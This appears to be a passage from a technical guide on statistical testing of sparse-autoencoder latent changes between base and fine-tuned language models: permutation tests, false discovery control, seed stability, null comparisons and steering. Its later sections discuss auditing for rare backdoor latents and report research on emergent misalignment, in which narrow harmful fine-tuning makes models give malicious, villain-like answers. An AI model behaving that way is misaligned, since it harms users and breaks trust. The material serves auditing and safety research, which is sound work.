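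A paired permutation test needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution beyond what follows from swapping the models' labels:

1. For each document, subtract the latent's firing rate in the base model from its rate in the fine-tuned model.
2. Average these differences.
3. Flip the sign of each difference with probability one half, which is the same as swapping the two models' labels on that document, and average again.
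4. Repeat step 3 many times, for example 9,999, and let $b$ be the number of averages at least as far from zero as the real one. The p-value is $(b+1)/10{,}000$.

Each round should flip the signs of the differences for the same documents in every latent. This preserves the correlations between latents, which matter when a researcher tests thousands of them. Latents that fire in very few documents can't reach a low p-value. If only five documents show a difference, there are 32 possible sign patterns, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

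A document-level bootstrap gives a confidence interval instead. The researcher draws 1,000 documents at random with replacement, keeps both models' results for each document together, and recalculates everything, including any size factor. After perhaps 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages, but a log fold change corrected by an estimated size factor is more complicated. The method fails for rare latents. If a latent fires in only three of the 1,000 documents, about 5% of the repetitions will include none of those three, and the log fold change will be undefined.

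Neither method detects a composition effect, and with enough documents a permutation test will report compositional bias as a significant change.

### Count models and rank tests

A researcher could also give the document counts to DESeq2 or edgeR. Both assume that counts follow a negative binomial distribution, which helps when an experiment has only two or three samples per group. With hundreds of samples, the assumption is less useful and may cause errors.

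Li, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Exaggerated false positives by popular differential expression methods*, took 109 melanoma samples, 51 from before immunotherapy and 58 from during it, and shuffled the "before" and "during" labels 1,000 times. DESeq2 flagged more genes as changed in the shuffled data than in the real data for 85% of the shuffled datasets, and edgeR did so for 79%. Of the 319 genes that edgeR flagged in the real data, it also flagged 194 in at least half of the shuffled datasets.

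The likely cause was outliers that didn't fit the assumed distribution. Genes with large fold changes were more likely to be false findings, and the falsely identified genes often had immune functions, so a biologist could easily have believed the findings.

Li and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which uses only the order of the values, so it is less sensitive to outliers. In their simulations with planted differences, it was the only one of six methods that consistently kept false discoveries at the intended level. But *Neglecting the impact of normalization in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulations* showed that the comparison was unfair because the other methods included a normalization step and the rank test did not. When the rank test included that step, it also produced too many false discoveries.

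The original team accepted this criticism in *Response to "Neglecting normalization impact in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulation"* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2024). The result from the shuffled labels still stands, since it didn't depend on planted differences. In *Winsorization greatly reduces false positives by popular differential expression methods*, Yang, Zhang and Chen (2024) found that capping extreme values removes much of the problem in DESeq2 and edgeR. However, Ge and colleagues still found too many false discoveries in simulations without outliers.

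In the same dispute, Ge and colleagues showed that an unnecessary size factor can do harm. When they simulated samples that needed no correction for scale, applying TMM before the rank test raised the false discovery rate from 3.5% to 7.9%, against a target of 5%.

Using a rank test doesn't correct for the wrong unit of replication, either. The cell-level method that did badly in Squair and colleagues' injured mice was a Wilcoxon rank-sum test. Rank tests also need enough samples. In Li and colleagues' data, the Wilcoxon test had almost no power at a 1% false discovery rate with fewer than eight samples per group.

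When two models run on the same documents, the paired rank test is the signed-rank test, which ranks the per-document differences. Both this test and the permutation test should suit latent counts better than a negative binomial model, because a latent can fire hundreds of times in a single legal text. This is an inference from sequencing data, not a result on latents.

### Which claims need which repetitions

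Testing on more documents can show that two particular checkpoints differ, but not that the training recipe caused the difference. Fine-tuning again on the same data with a different random seed might have changed other latents.

| Claim | What the researcher has to repeat |
|---|---|
| These two checkpoints differ on this kind of text | The measurement, on many documents or prompts |
| This training recipe changes the latent | The fine-tuning, with different seeds |
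| The latent is not an accident of one dictionary | The dictionary training, with different seeds |

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes the same base model $R$ times and measures every run on the same $n$ documents. The estimated average effect of the recipe has a variance of roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{doc}}^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the spread between runs and $\sigma_{\text{doc}}$ the spread between documents. More documents shrink only the second term, just as more cells per mouse don't make up for having few mice.

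Fine-tuning runs are expensive, so $R$ is usually small. With three runs of one recipe and three of another, there are 20 ways to assign the labels, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. With five of each, it is 0.008, which is still far too high for a search through thousands of latents. A few extra runs are more useful for checking a short list of latents already chosen on other grounds.

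### How well dictionaries with different seeds agree

Several studies have trained the same SAE repeatedly and counted how many latents reappear. Two latents usually count as a match if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which is very unlikely by chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs for several models, including Llama 3 8B. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated each latent's probability of reappearing. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs per setting on Pythia-70M, a very small model. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking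 Models Learn When* (2025) also report seed checks on their own dictionaries.

| Source | Number of latents | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, k = 64 | 16,384 | 75% on average |
| Lim and colleagues, k = 64 | 8,192 | 64% in both other runs |
| Lim and colleagues, k = 256 | 8,192 | 3% in both other runs |
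| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512; 4,096; 32,768 | 92%; 87%; 55% |
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | 15 | 93% |

Larger dictionaries agree less, as do TopK dictionaries with a higher k. The 3% figure is an extreme case, because only 21% of that dictionary's latents fired often enough to count as live. Even among those, only about 16% were stable. These studies may overstate agreement. The first three teams used the same data in the same order for every run, which Lim and colleagues say probably makes latents easier to match.

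Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic and report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents in TopK SAEs. This average is consistent with the lower figures. If 70% of latents matched at 0.98 and the 30% that failed to reappear matched at 0.40, the average would still be about 0.81.

The share of unstable latents also depends on the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent unstable if it reappears in at most 5% of runs. About 10% of latents were unstable with TopK at k = 64, 3% to 5% with JumpReLU, and under 1% with an L1 penalty, though the L1 dictionaries reconstructed the activations less well. A stable latent can still be wrong, because a systematic error could recur with every seed. An L1 penalty caused such an error in Minder and colleagues' crosscoder, where it produced false chat-only latents.

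Unstable latents tend to fire rarely. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, they fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Lim and colleagues could predict stability from a single run with a classifier that used six simple statistics. It ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency alone. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction lay to its neighbors in the same dictionary. They were surprised to find that latents with closer neighbors were more stable. Predicting stability this way could be a quick first check, but it still needs testing on latents that fine-tuning has changed.

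A good label doesn't replace the check. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Stable latents largely disappeared, but automatic labels could still score well.

How much the seed matters depends on the method. If both models go through one fixed SAE, a change in a latent's firing rate reflects a difference in their activations, whichever seed produced the SAE. The seed affects whether that latent is a sensible unit to report. With a crosscoder, the measured change comes from dictionary training, so repeating the training matters more. Jiralerspong and Bricken, for instance, found some narrow latents in only two or three of five runs.

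Retraining with a new seed is a weaker test of replication when every run starts from the same dictionary. Batra and colleagues retrained their adapted dictionaries with another seed and found an average similarity of 0.93, but both runs began from the same base-model SAE. Their result shows that the adaptation is repeatable but leaves open whether an independent base dictionary would contain the same latents.

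A reasonable procedure is to repeat the comparison with about three independent dictionaries and check whether each changed latent has a counterpart that changed in the same direction. A missing counterpart doesn't prove the change was false, because another dictionary may have divided the same concept differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents span much the same subspace in every run, even though their individual directions differ. The researcher should therefore also check whether nearby latents changed as a group.

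### Choosing null comparisons

A null comparison runs the entire analysis on a pair that should show no relevant difference. *evalci* (2026) reports that a model that samples its answers can differ between two runs of a test by more than the reported gap between two different models. The analysis is therefore likely to list some latents as "changed" even when nothing has changed.

| Null comparison | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
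|---|---|---|
| One model on two halves of the prompts | Chance differences between texts, and tests that are too lenient | Compositional bias and variation between training runs |
| Two fine-tunes that differ only in seed | Variation between training runs | Effects of format or topic, which both runs share |
| A fine-tune on harmless data of the same format | Effects of format, topic and further training in general | Variation between runs, unless the researcher repeats both fine-tunes |

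For the first comparison, the split has to keep whole documents or groups of paraphrases together. The researcher should repeat the split many times, because a single one may be unusually good or bad. When models write their own answers, Kaplan's version compares two independent samples from the same model.

A better null for paired data is to swap the two models' labels on a random half of the documents and then run the full analysis, including normalization. Splitting the prompts doesn't test a paired analysis, because the two halves have no documents in common. Running one model twice on identical text gives a difference of zero, apart from numerical error.

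Two fine-tunes that use the same recipe but different seeds usually show real differences, which come from the seed rather than the recipe. The spread between them slightly overstates the noise in a comparison of one fine-tune with the base model, because both fine-tunes add random variation. If the runs vary independently, the spread is about 1.4 times ($\sqrt{2}$) the variation from a single fine-tune.

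Kaplan applied the harmless-data design to medical advice, fine-tuning models on correct answers and on subtly harmful ones. Harmful advice changed the models' behavior far more than correct advice did. If a latent changed equally in both fine-tunes, the harm in the advice probably wouldn't be the cause. The two datasets have to match in answer length and topic, or differences in the text mix will affect the comparison again. Kaplan also cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on benign data weakened safety training, so an auditor shouldn't dismiss a latent just because it changed in the control too.

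The null comparison should include the labeling step, since the ordinary model in Bricken and colleagues' stage-wise experiment also produced many suspicious labels. Researchers also need to test the method on a known change, because a method that never reports anything would pass every null comparison. Kaplan created a graded change by varying the harmful share of the training data from none to all. The same design applied to latents would show how small a change the analysis can detect.

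## Controlling false discoveries across thousands of latents

If a researcher tests 16,000 latents and fine-tuning changed none of them, a cut-off of p < 0.05 will still flag about 800. Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) limits the fraction of such errors in the final list. But it only addresses chance errors, so a latent that seems to fall only because others rose and the total is fixed can easily stay on the list.

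### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Suppose the researcher reports $R$ latents as changed, and $F$ of them did not change. The FDR is the expected value of $F/R$, counted as zero when the list is empty:

$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{F}{\max(R,1)}\right]$$

Benjamini and Hochberg published the standard way to control it in 1995. To apply their procedure (BH) to $K$ latents at level $\alpha$, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

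$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,\alpha}{K}$$

The $k$ latents with the smallest p-values are the discoveries. Here are ten invented p-values at a level of 0.10:

| Rank | p-value | BH cut-off | Benjamini-Yekutieli cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.0205 |
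| 7 to 10 | 0.35, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.070 to 0.100 | 0.0239 to 0.0341 |

BH gives five discoveries. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) shows that if the tests are independent, the FDR is exactly $\alpha K_0/K$, where $K_0$ of the $K$ latents are unchanged. The FDR is an average over repetitions of the study, so a single list at the 10% level can contain no false entries or many.

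The last column is for tests that depend on each other in unknown ways. Benjamini and Yekutieli (BY) showed in 2001 that BH still controls the FDR under any dependence if the researcher first divides $\alpha$ by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1K$. For ten tests this sum is 2.93, and only the first latent passes. For 16,000 latents it is about 10.3, so BY at 0.10 is the same as BH at roughly 0.01.

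The older Bonferroni correction, which keeps a latent only if its p-value is below $\alpha/K$, also works under any dependence. It keeps two of the ten latents, one more than BY. BY is more lenient only when the number of discoveries exceeds the sum, which for 16,000 latents means more than ten discoveries.

### Correlated, split and duplicated latents

Latents are rarely independent, since many activate on the same documents. Wang's note also proves that BH still controls the false discovery rate under positive dependence, which roughly means that a small p-value for one latent never makes small p-values for the others less likely. This condition is hard to verify for latents, because some rise and fall together while others share a fixed total, so that a rise in one means a fall in others.

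Even when the guarantee holds, correlation between features can produce many false discoveries at once. In *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) applied BH at 5% to thousands of simulated and label-shuffled biological datasets with no true differences. More than 95% of the datasets gave no discoveries, as expected, but in the rest BH sometimes reported as many as 20% of the features. In data on about 65 correlated metabolites, it sometimes reported about 85%.

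A long list of changed latents is therefore weak evidence that any of them are real. If an analysis reports 300 changed latents and most concern legal language, a few unusual contracts could explain them all. Kanduri and colleagues suggest checking whether the reported features are strongly correlated, and counting how many features the same analysis reports after shuffling the labels. They recommend the Benjamini-Yekutieli (BY) procedure as a compromise, because it made bursts of false discoveries rarer and smaller, though it also found fewer of the real differences they planted.

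A dictionary can also split one concept into several latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into separate ones for commas, periods and question marks. This affects the FDR because BH counts latents, not concepts. If a list contains nine fragments of one concept that really changed and one false discovery, 10% of the latents are false, but half of the concepts are.

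Splitting also makes changes harder to detect. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* sets out the simplest model of splitting, in which each new latent has the old one's direction but fires on only part of its text. If a latent with a z-score of 4.5 splits into three equal parts, each part has a z-score of about 2.6. Among 16,000 latents at a level of 0.10, the original would pass if the list had one other entry, but the parts would pass only if it had about 1,500.

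One remedy is to combine near-duplicate latents before testing. Geneticists have a similar problem because people often inherit neighboring variants together. *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS* describes a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure that first reduces the variants to a roughly independent set. A researcher could similarly sum the activity of latents with nearly the same direction. The grouping must not depend on which latents changed.

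Grouping by similarity doesn't help with absorption, where a general latent doesn't fire on cases that a more specific latent covers. For example, a latent for numbers might not fire on dates. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. If fine-tuning weakened the date latent so much that it stopped firing, the number latent might start firing on dates instead. One change would then produce two discoveries, and the number latent's label would be misleading.

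### When the null hypothesis is the wrong one

BH and BY start from p-values, which may test a hypothesis the researcher isn't interested in. In the five-latent toy table, only E changed, but the fixed total makes A to D appear to fall by 20%. If the activities are independent counts, the z-score for A is $(320-400)/\sqrt{320+400} = -3.0$.

| Latent | True change | z-score | z-score with 100 times the data |
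|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | −3.0 | −30 |
| B | None | −2.6 | −26 |
| C | None | −2.1 | −21 |
| D | None | −1.4 | −14 |
| E | 26-fold rise | 13.4 | 134 |

With the original data, BH at 0.10 reports A, B, C and E, so three of the four discoveries are false. With 100 times the data, all five latents pass at any usual level, and four of the five discoveries are false. BY and Bonferroni give the same list, because they only make the cut-off stricter.

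These p-values correctly test whether each latent's share of the total stayed the same, but not whether its activity did. The proofs of FDR control assume that an unchanged latent's p-value falls below any cut-off $\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. For A, this probability approaches 1 as more data makes the estimate more precise around the wrong value, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

Nixon, Gloor and Silverman (2024), in *Beyond Normalization*, call this "unacknowledged bias" and give a real example from sequencing. Laboratory tests had shown that only 27 of the 1,600 gene variants in an experiment helped cells grow in the presence of a toxin. At a sample size of ten, DESeq2, which corrects its p-values with BH by default, reported about 1,500 variants as changed, so at least 98% of its discoveries were false.

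It isn't always clear whether a long list of discoveries is due to bias. Gloor, Nixon and Silverman (2025), in *Explicit Scale Simulation for analysis of RNA-sequencing count data with ALDEx2*, compared 86 samples of yeast with and without one gene. DESeq2 reported that 79% of the 5,891 transcripts had changed, which they consider biologically unrealistic. Allowing for uncertainty about the scale reduced ALDEx2's list from 4,172 transcripts to 205. But removing a gene could slightly change the expression of most other genes, in which case many of the dropped transcripts did change, but too little to matter.

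Fine-tuning a language model usually alters many of its weights, so almost every latent that fires will probably change at least a little on the same text. With enough documents, a test against exactly zero change would flag nearly all of these latents as changed, even without any compositional bias.

### Correcting the scale and testing for a minimum change

Correcting the scale comes first. In the toy table, the size factor of 0.8 brings the z-scores of A through D to zero. But a size factor is an estimate, and if it is wrong by 1%, an unchanged latent that fires 200,000 times in each model still has a z-score of about 3, assuming independent firings.

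The researcher can allow for small errors like this by testing against a minimum change instead of zero. A method called TREAT does this for genes. If $x$ is the estimated log fold change, $s$ its standard error and $e$ the smallest change of interest, *Topconfects* gives the p-value as

$$p(e) = 1 - F\!\left(\frac{|x|-e}{s}\right) + 1 - F\!\left(\frac{|x|+e}{s}\right)$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the t distribution, which is nearly normal when there are hundreds of documents. Setting $e = 0$ gives the ordinary two-sided test.

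A common shortcut is to test against zero and then discard latents with a small estimated change. *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2* explains that the FDR then no longer applies to the filtered list, because the p-values still test against a change of zero. Suppose a latent has an estimated log fold change of 1.1 and a standard error of 0.4. It passes a cut-off of 1, and its p-value against zero is 0.006. But its p-value against a minimum change of 1 is 0.40, so there is little evidence that the true change exceeds 1. *edgeR v4* adds that such shortcuts tend to favor weakly expressed genes, so with latents they would favor rare ones.

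The minimum has to be larger than any remaining bias. In the toy table with 100 times the data and no scale correction, a minimum of 0.5 leaves only E on the list, while a minimum of 0.25 keeps all five latents. The scale correction is still needed with a high minimum. With the same bias of −0.32, a true rise of 0.7 would look like a rise of 0.38 and fail a minimum of 0.5, while a true fall of 0.3 would look like a fall of 0.62 and could pass.

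A null comparison also gives an estimate of the FDR that doesn't rely on p-values, as a further check. For any cut-off, the researcher divides the average number of latents that pass in the null runs by the number that pass in the real comparison. If 240 latents pass in the real comparison and 60 in an average null run, the estimated FDR is 25%. If a stricter cut-off leaves 100 latents in the real comparison and 5 in an average null run, the estimate falls to 5%.

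The estimate includes only errors that occur in both the null comparison and the real one. Swapping the models' labels on random documents mixes both models into each group, which removes the offset between them. This null would therefore not reveal the false decreases in A to D. A fine-tune on harmless data of the same format might reveal them, but only if it shifts the total by a similar amount.

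Such a check can show that a method is unusable. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tested methods for auditing how a language model's answers depend on combinations of personal attributes, such as gender identity and sexual orientation. Two variants of published methods reported a false positive in every dataset that had no planted effect. The paper also found that a regression detected more planted effects with BH than with Bonferroni, but a much smaller fraction of the discoveries with BH were real.

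### Knockoffs and e-values for latents

Two studies apply formal error control to SAE latents, though neither compares two models. Enkhbayar looked for latents in Pythia-70M that carry information about whether a movie review is positive or negative, using Model-X knockoffs, a method from *Panning for Gold* (2016). A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent that has the same correlations with the other latents but no information about the label beyond what the real latents contain. The procedure has four steps:

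1. Generate a knockoff for every latent without looking at the labels.
2. Fit one model that predicts the label from all the latents and knockoffs together.
3. For each latent $j$, subtract the size of the knockoff's coefficient from the size of the real latent's coefficient to get $W_j$.
4. Select the latents with $W_j \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest cut-off $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

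For an uninformative latent, $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents with $W_j$ below $-t$ therefore estimates how many uninformative latents have $W_j$ above $t$.

Enkhbayar used 4,096 review sentences and the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 latents. At a target FDR of 0.10, the method selected 129 latents. By the formula, at most 11 latents could have had a $W_j$ at or below the negative of the cut-off.

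The guarantee requires the knockoffs to match the latents' true joint distribution. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian, which poorly describes latents that are often exactly zero. In *Robust inference with knockoffs*, Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018) prove that the possible increase in the FDR is proportional to the error in the assumed distribution. They also note that matching only means and covariances can fail when features have heavy tails. However, when simulations in *ARK* (2023) estimated the distribution from the data, the FDR was between 0.14 and 0.21 for a target of 0.20. The size of the error for sparse latents is still unknown.

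A latent can miss the cut-off because the evidence is too weak or because it has a duplicate, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious doesn't follow. Barber and colleagues explain that a feature counts as null if it adds no information once all the others are known. If two latents are identical, neither adds anything to the other, so both count as null even if they carry a strong signal.

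Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* tests whether a latent is necessary for a behavior by removing the latent's contribution and comparing the model with and without it. It summarizes the evidence as an e-value, a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An e-value is like the money you have after starting with one dollar and making a bet that is fair or unfavorable under the null. If the null is true, the probability of ending up with 100 dollars or more is at most 1%.

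Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced a version of BH for e-values, called e-BH. It sorts them from largest to smallest and reports the top $k$, for the largest $k$ that satisfies

$$e_{[k]} \ge \frac{K}{k\,\alpha}$$

The e-BH procedure controls the FDR under any dependence without the BY correction, which is a clear advantage for latents. With the kind of e-values Khera uses, researchers can also keep adding prompts and stop whenever they like. However, the e-values must be large, so a single discovery among 16,000 latents at an FDR level of 0.10 requires an e-value of at least 160,000.

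Khera tested 89 candidate latents in GPT-2 small on a task where the model must identify which of two people receives something. At a level of 0.05, the method reported six latents, so each had an e-value of at least 297. Five of the six had published interpretations that fit the task. Gaussian knockoffs found none on the same data, but the comparison is not quite fair because knockoffs test for association rather than necessity.

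E-values could be adapted to compare two models on the same documents. Let $s_i$ be +1 if a latent is more active in the fine-tuned model on document $i$ and −1 if it is less active, leaving out ties. With a fixed stake $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the product

$$E = \prod_i (1 + \lambda s_i)$$

is an e-value for the hypothesis that both signs are equally likely on every document, given the earlier ones. With a stake of 0.5, 30 rises and 10 falls give an e-value of about 187. This design is untested on latents, and it has the same weakness as the p-values above. With a stake on falls instead of rises, the false falls of A to D would eventually produce enormous e-values.

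### Choosing and testing latents on the same data

Latents at the top of a ranking are there partly by luck, so their estimated changes tend to be too large. *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2* shows this effect in gene data by splitting one dataset in half. Of the 100 genes with the largest fold changes in one half, only 21 were in the top 100 in the other. With shrinkage, which pulls poorly supported changes toward zero, 81 were in both lists. Shrinkage would probably also help with rare latents, whose estimated changes are poorly supported too.

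The FDR guarantee applies to the full list of reported latents and doesn't carry over to a subset selected afterward. If BH at 0.10 reports 200 latents, about 20 of them may be false discoveries. If an auditor then picks the ten with the most alarming labels, all ten could be among those 20. The guarantee also doesn't account for other dictionaries, layers or statistics that the researcher tried first and dropped.

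The usual answer is to choose latents on one set of documents and test them on another. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected latents with BH on 7,063 prompts, then used 1,755 other prompts to measure the effects of changing those latents. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses separate images for selection and scoring when it looks for features in one SAE that match a feature in another.

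Splitting the data leaves fewer documents for each step but also reduces the number of tests. If the first half produces a shortlist of 40 latents, a single discovery in the second half needs a p-value of at most 0.0025 instead of about 0.000006. The split has to keep related documents in the same half, as in a null comparison.

Labels also need testing on new text, because a label based on the documents where a latent changed most may describe those documents rather than the latent. A researcher can test a label by using it to predict which unseen passages will activate the latent, then measuring how often the predictions are right. None of these checks removes bias, since the false decreases in A through D would appear in both halves.

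### Missed changes

FDR control does not limit missed changes, and a method that reports nothing has an FDR of zero. In the experiment with 1,600 gene variants, Nixon and colleagues also ran ALDEx2 with a deliberately excessive allowance for scale uncertainty. It made no false discoveries but found only five of the 27 real changes.

In an audit, missing a change can be much worse than reporting a false one. Suppose a backdoor latent fires only in the fine-tuned model. In a paired permutation test, a latent that fires in $n$ documents can't have a two-sided p-value below $2/2^n$. If the backdoor latent is the only changed latent among 16,000, it has to fire in at least 19 documents to pass BH at 0.10. If the trigger occurs in one document in 10,000, the audit needs about 190,000 documents.

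Testing fewer latents lowers this requirement. If the researcher chooses 200 latents in advance, for example those whose labels mention deception, refusal or security, 12 documents are enough. DESeq2 reduces the number of tests by leaving out genes with low average counts, but a filter like that could drop the backdoor latent. Enkhbayar likewise selected latents by activity, which left 32,256 untested.

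The FDR level should also depend on how the list of latents will be used. If a researcher will check every latent on the list by steering, a false entry wastes only a little time, so an FDR of 0.30 may be sensible for a first screen. The level should be much stricter if the list will go straight into a public report.

An audit may also need to show that some latents did not change, such as those for refusing harmful requests. A p-value above the cut-off doesn't show this, because there may have been too little data to detect a change. DESeq2 offers a reversed test, in which the null hypothesis is that the change is at least as large as some limit. Suppose the limit is a log2 fold change of 0.5 and firings are independent. A latent that fires about 100 times in each model would pass at the 5% level only if its estimated change were below about 0.16 in either direction. A latent that fires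 ten times in each model could not pass even with an estimated change of zero.

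## From a changed latent to a claim about behavior

A latent's activity can change a lot without affecting what the model writes, because the effect also depends on how strongly later layers respond to that latent. Let $F$ measure the behavior of interest, for example the log-probability of a harmful answer. If fine-tuning changes latent $i$'s activation by a small amount $\Delta a_i$, the effect is roughly

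$$\Delta F \approx \Delta a_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\nabla F)$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the latent's decoder direction and $\nabla F$ is the gradient of $F$ with respect to the activation vector. The product in parentheses is the change in $F$ per unit of activation. A table of latent activity contains only the first factor, so it can put latents in the wrong order, as in this invented example:

| Latent | Change in activation | Effect per unit | Effect on $F$ |
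|---|---|---|---|
| Line breaks | +5 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Refusal | −0.1 | −2 | 0.2 |

The line-break latent changed 50 times as much, but the refusal latent had 40 times the effect.

Many latents mainly register what the model has read. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave latents in two Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. The input score measures how well the tokens that activate a latent match the tokens its decoder direction favors. The output score measures whether amplifying the latent makes the model likely to write those favored tokens. Few latents scored high on both. Latents in the first half of the network had high input scores, those in the last third had high output scores, and those in between scored low on both.

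One latent in an early layer fired on the word "primary", but amplifying it either did nothing or made the model repeat "school". Amplifying a latent in a later layer produced fluent sentences about hair, though the tokens that activated it didn't overlap with the ones it promoted. Labels usually come from the text that activates a latent, so they can be a poor guide to its effect. This is a particular concern for model diffs, which often use a middle layer.

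### Steering and ablation

Steering adds a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations while the model writes, and ablation removes the latent's contribution:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i \quad\text{(steering)}, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \quad\text{(zero-ablation)}$$

A negative $\alpha$ steers the latent down. Mean ablation sets the latent to its average value instead of zero, which disturbs the model less.

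| Test | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Steering the original model up | The direction can produce the behavior | Whether fine-tuning pushed it that far |
| Steering the fine-tuned model down | Opposing the direction can stop the behavior | Whether the latent caused the behavior |
| Ablating the latent in the fine-tuned model | The behavior depends on the latent | Which other latents it needs |

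A negative ablation result is weak evidence, because similar latents may do the same job, as they did in Bricken and colleagues' sleeper agent.

Steering can also work by a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can happen when a direction combines one part that varies with the input but doesn't affect later layers with another that would affect them but normally stays constant. Replacing the activation along this direction with its value from another input changes the second part too, so the output changes even though the model never used that direction to produce the behavior.

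The result of a steering test also depends on which control directions are used. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, with every direction scaled to disturb the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. The vector had a larger average effect than all 320 random directions, but this is an easy test because random directions in such a large space are almost perpendicular to any given vector. The paper also tested 320 directions built from the same training examples with randomly flipped signs. Four of these had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four pointed in nearly the same direction as it did. A useful control for a latent is to steer with other latents from the same list of changes.

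The safest place to measure an ablation's effect is in the model's answers. If researchers instead measure its effect on the latents in a later TopK dictionary, competition among those latents for the k active places affects the result again. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found that zeroing one latent changed which later latents were active in 74% to 89% of cases, across five pairs of public dictionaries.

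### The latents that rose most in GPT-4o

OpenAI researchers combined activity differences and steering to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong health advice, makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The study is Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which Wang and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They used a TopK SAE with 2.1 million latents and k = 64, trained on a middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, and proceeded as follows:

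1. They ran GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers, and averaged each latent's activation over all tokens except the system message.
2. They ordered the latents by how much their activation rose, averaged over nine fine-tuned models, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original model with each of these at one fixed strength and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
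4. For each of the 40, they found the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They then kept the ten latents with the strongest effect.

The strongest was latent #10, numbered by its rank among the increases, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent. In web text it fires on quotes from morally questionable characters, and in chats it fires on prompts instructing the model to adopt an unrestricted persona. Steering it up made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and steering it down reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Most of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm or fiction.

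The size of a latent's change reveals little about its effect. Ranked by how much they rose, the ten latents were 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573. None of the nine latents that rose most made the final list, and a search of the top 100 would have found only four of the ten. The ranking also changed with the prompts. When the team used examples from the fine-tuning data instead, the toxic-persona latent fell to rank 58 and two of the ten dropped out of the top 1,000. The ranks from the fine-tuning examples are more relevant to an auditor who doesn't yet know what behavior to look for.

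Wang and colleagues also offer a reason fine-tuning would strengthen this latent. When they steered the original model with it, training loss fell on all the incorrect-advice datasets but rose on almost all the correct ones. Activating the persona therefore helps the model predict bad advice, and malicious answers elsewhere could be a side effect.

They acknowledge that this was an easy case. They already knew the behavior, could elicit it with a few prompts, and compared models separated by only a short fine-tuning run.

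Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models, comparing each harmful fine-tune with a harmless one from the same domain. They chose 25 to 39 latents per model, mostly by their labels, from the 200 that changed most in each domain, and steered with them. Only 25 of the 126 latents chosen across the four models caused misalignment, and a latent's rank by activity didn't predict its effect.

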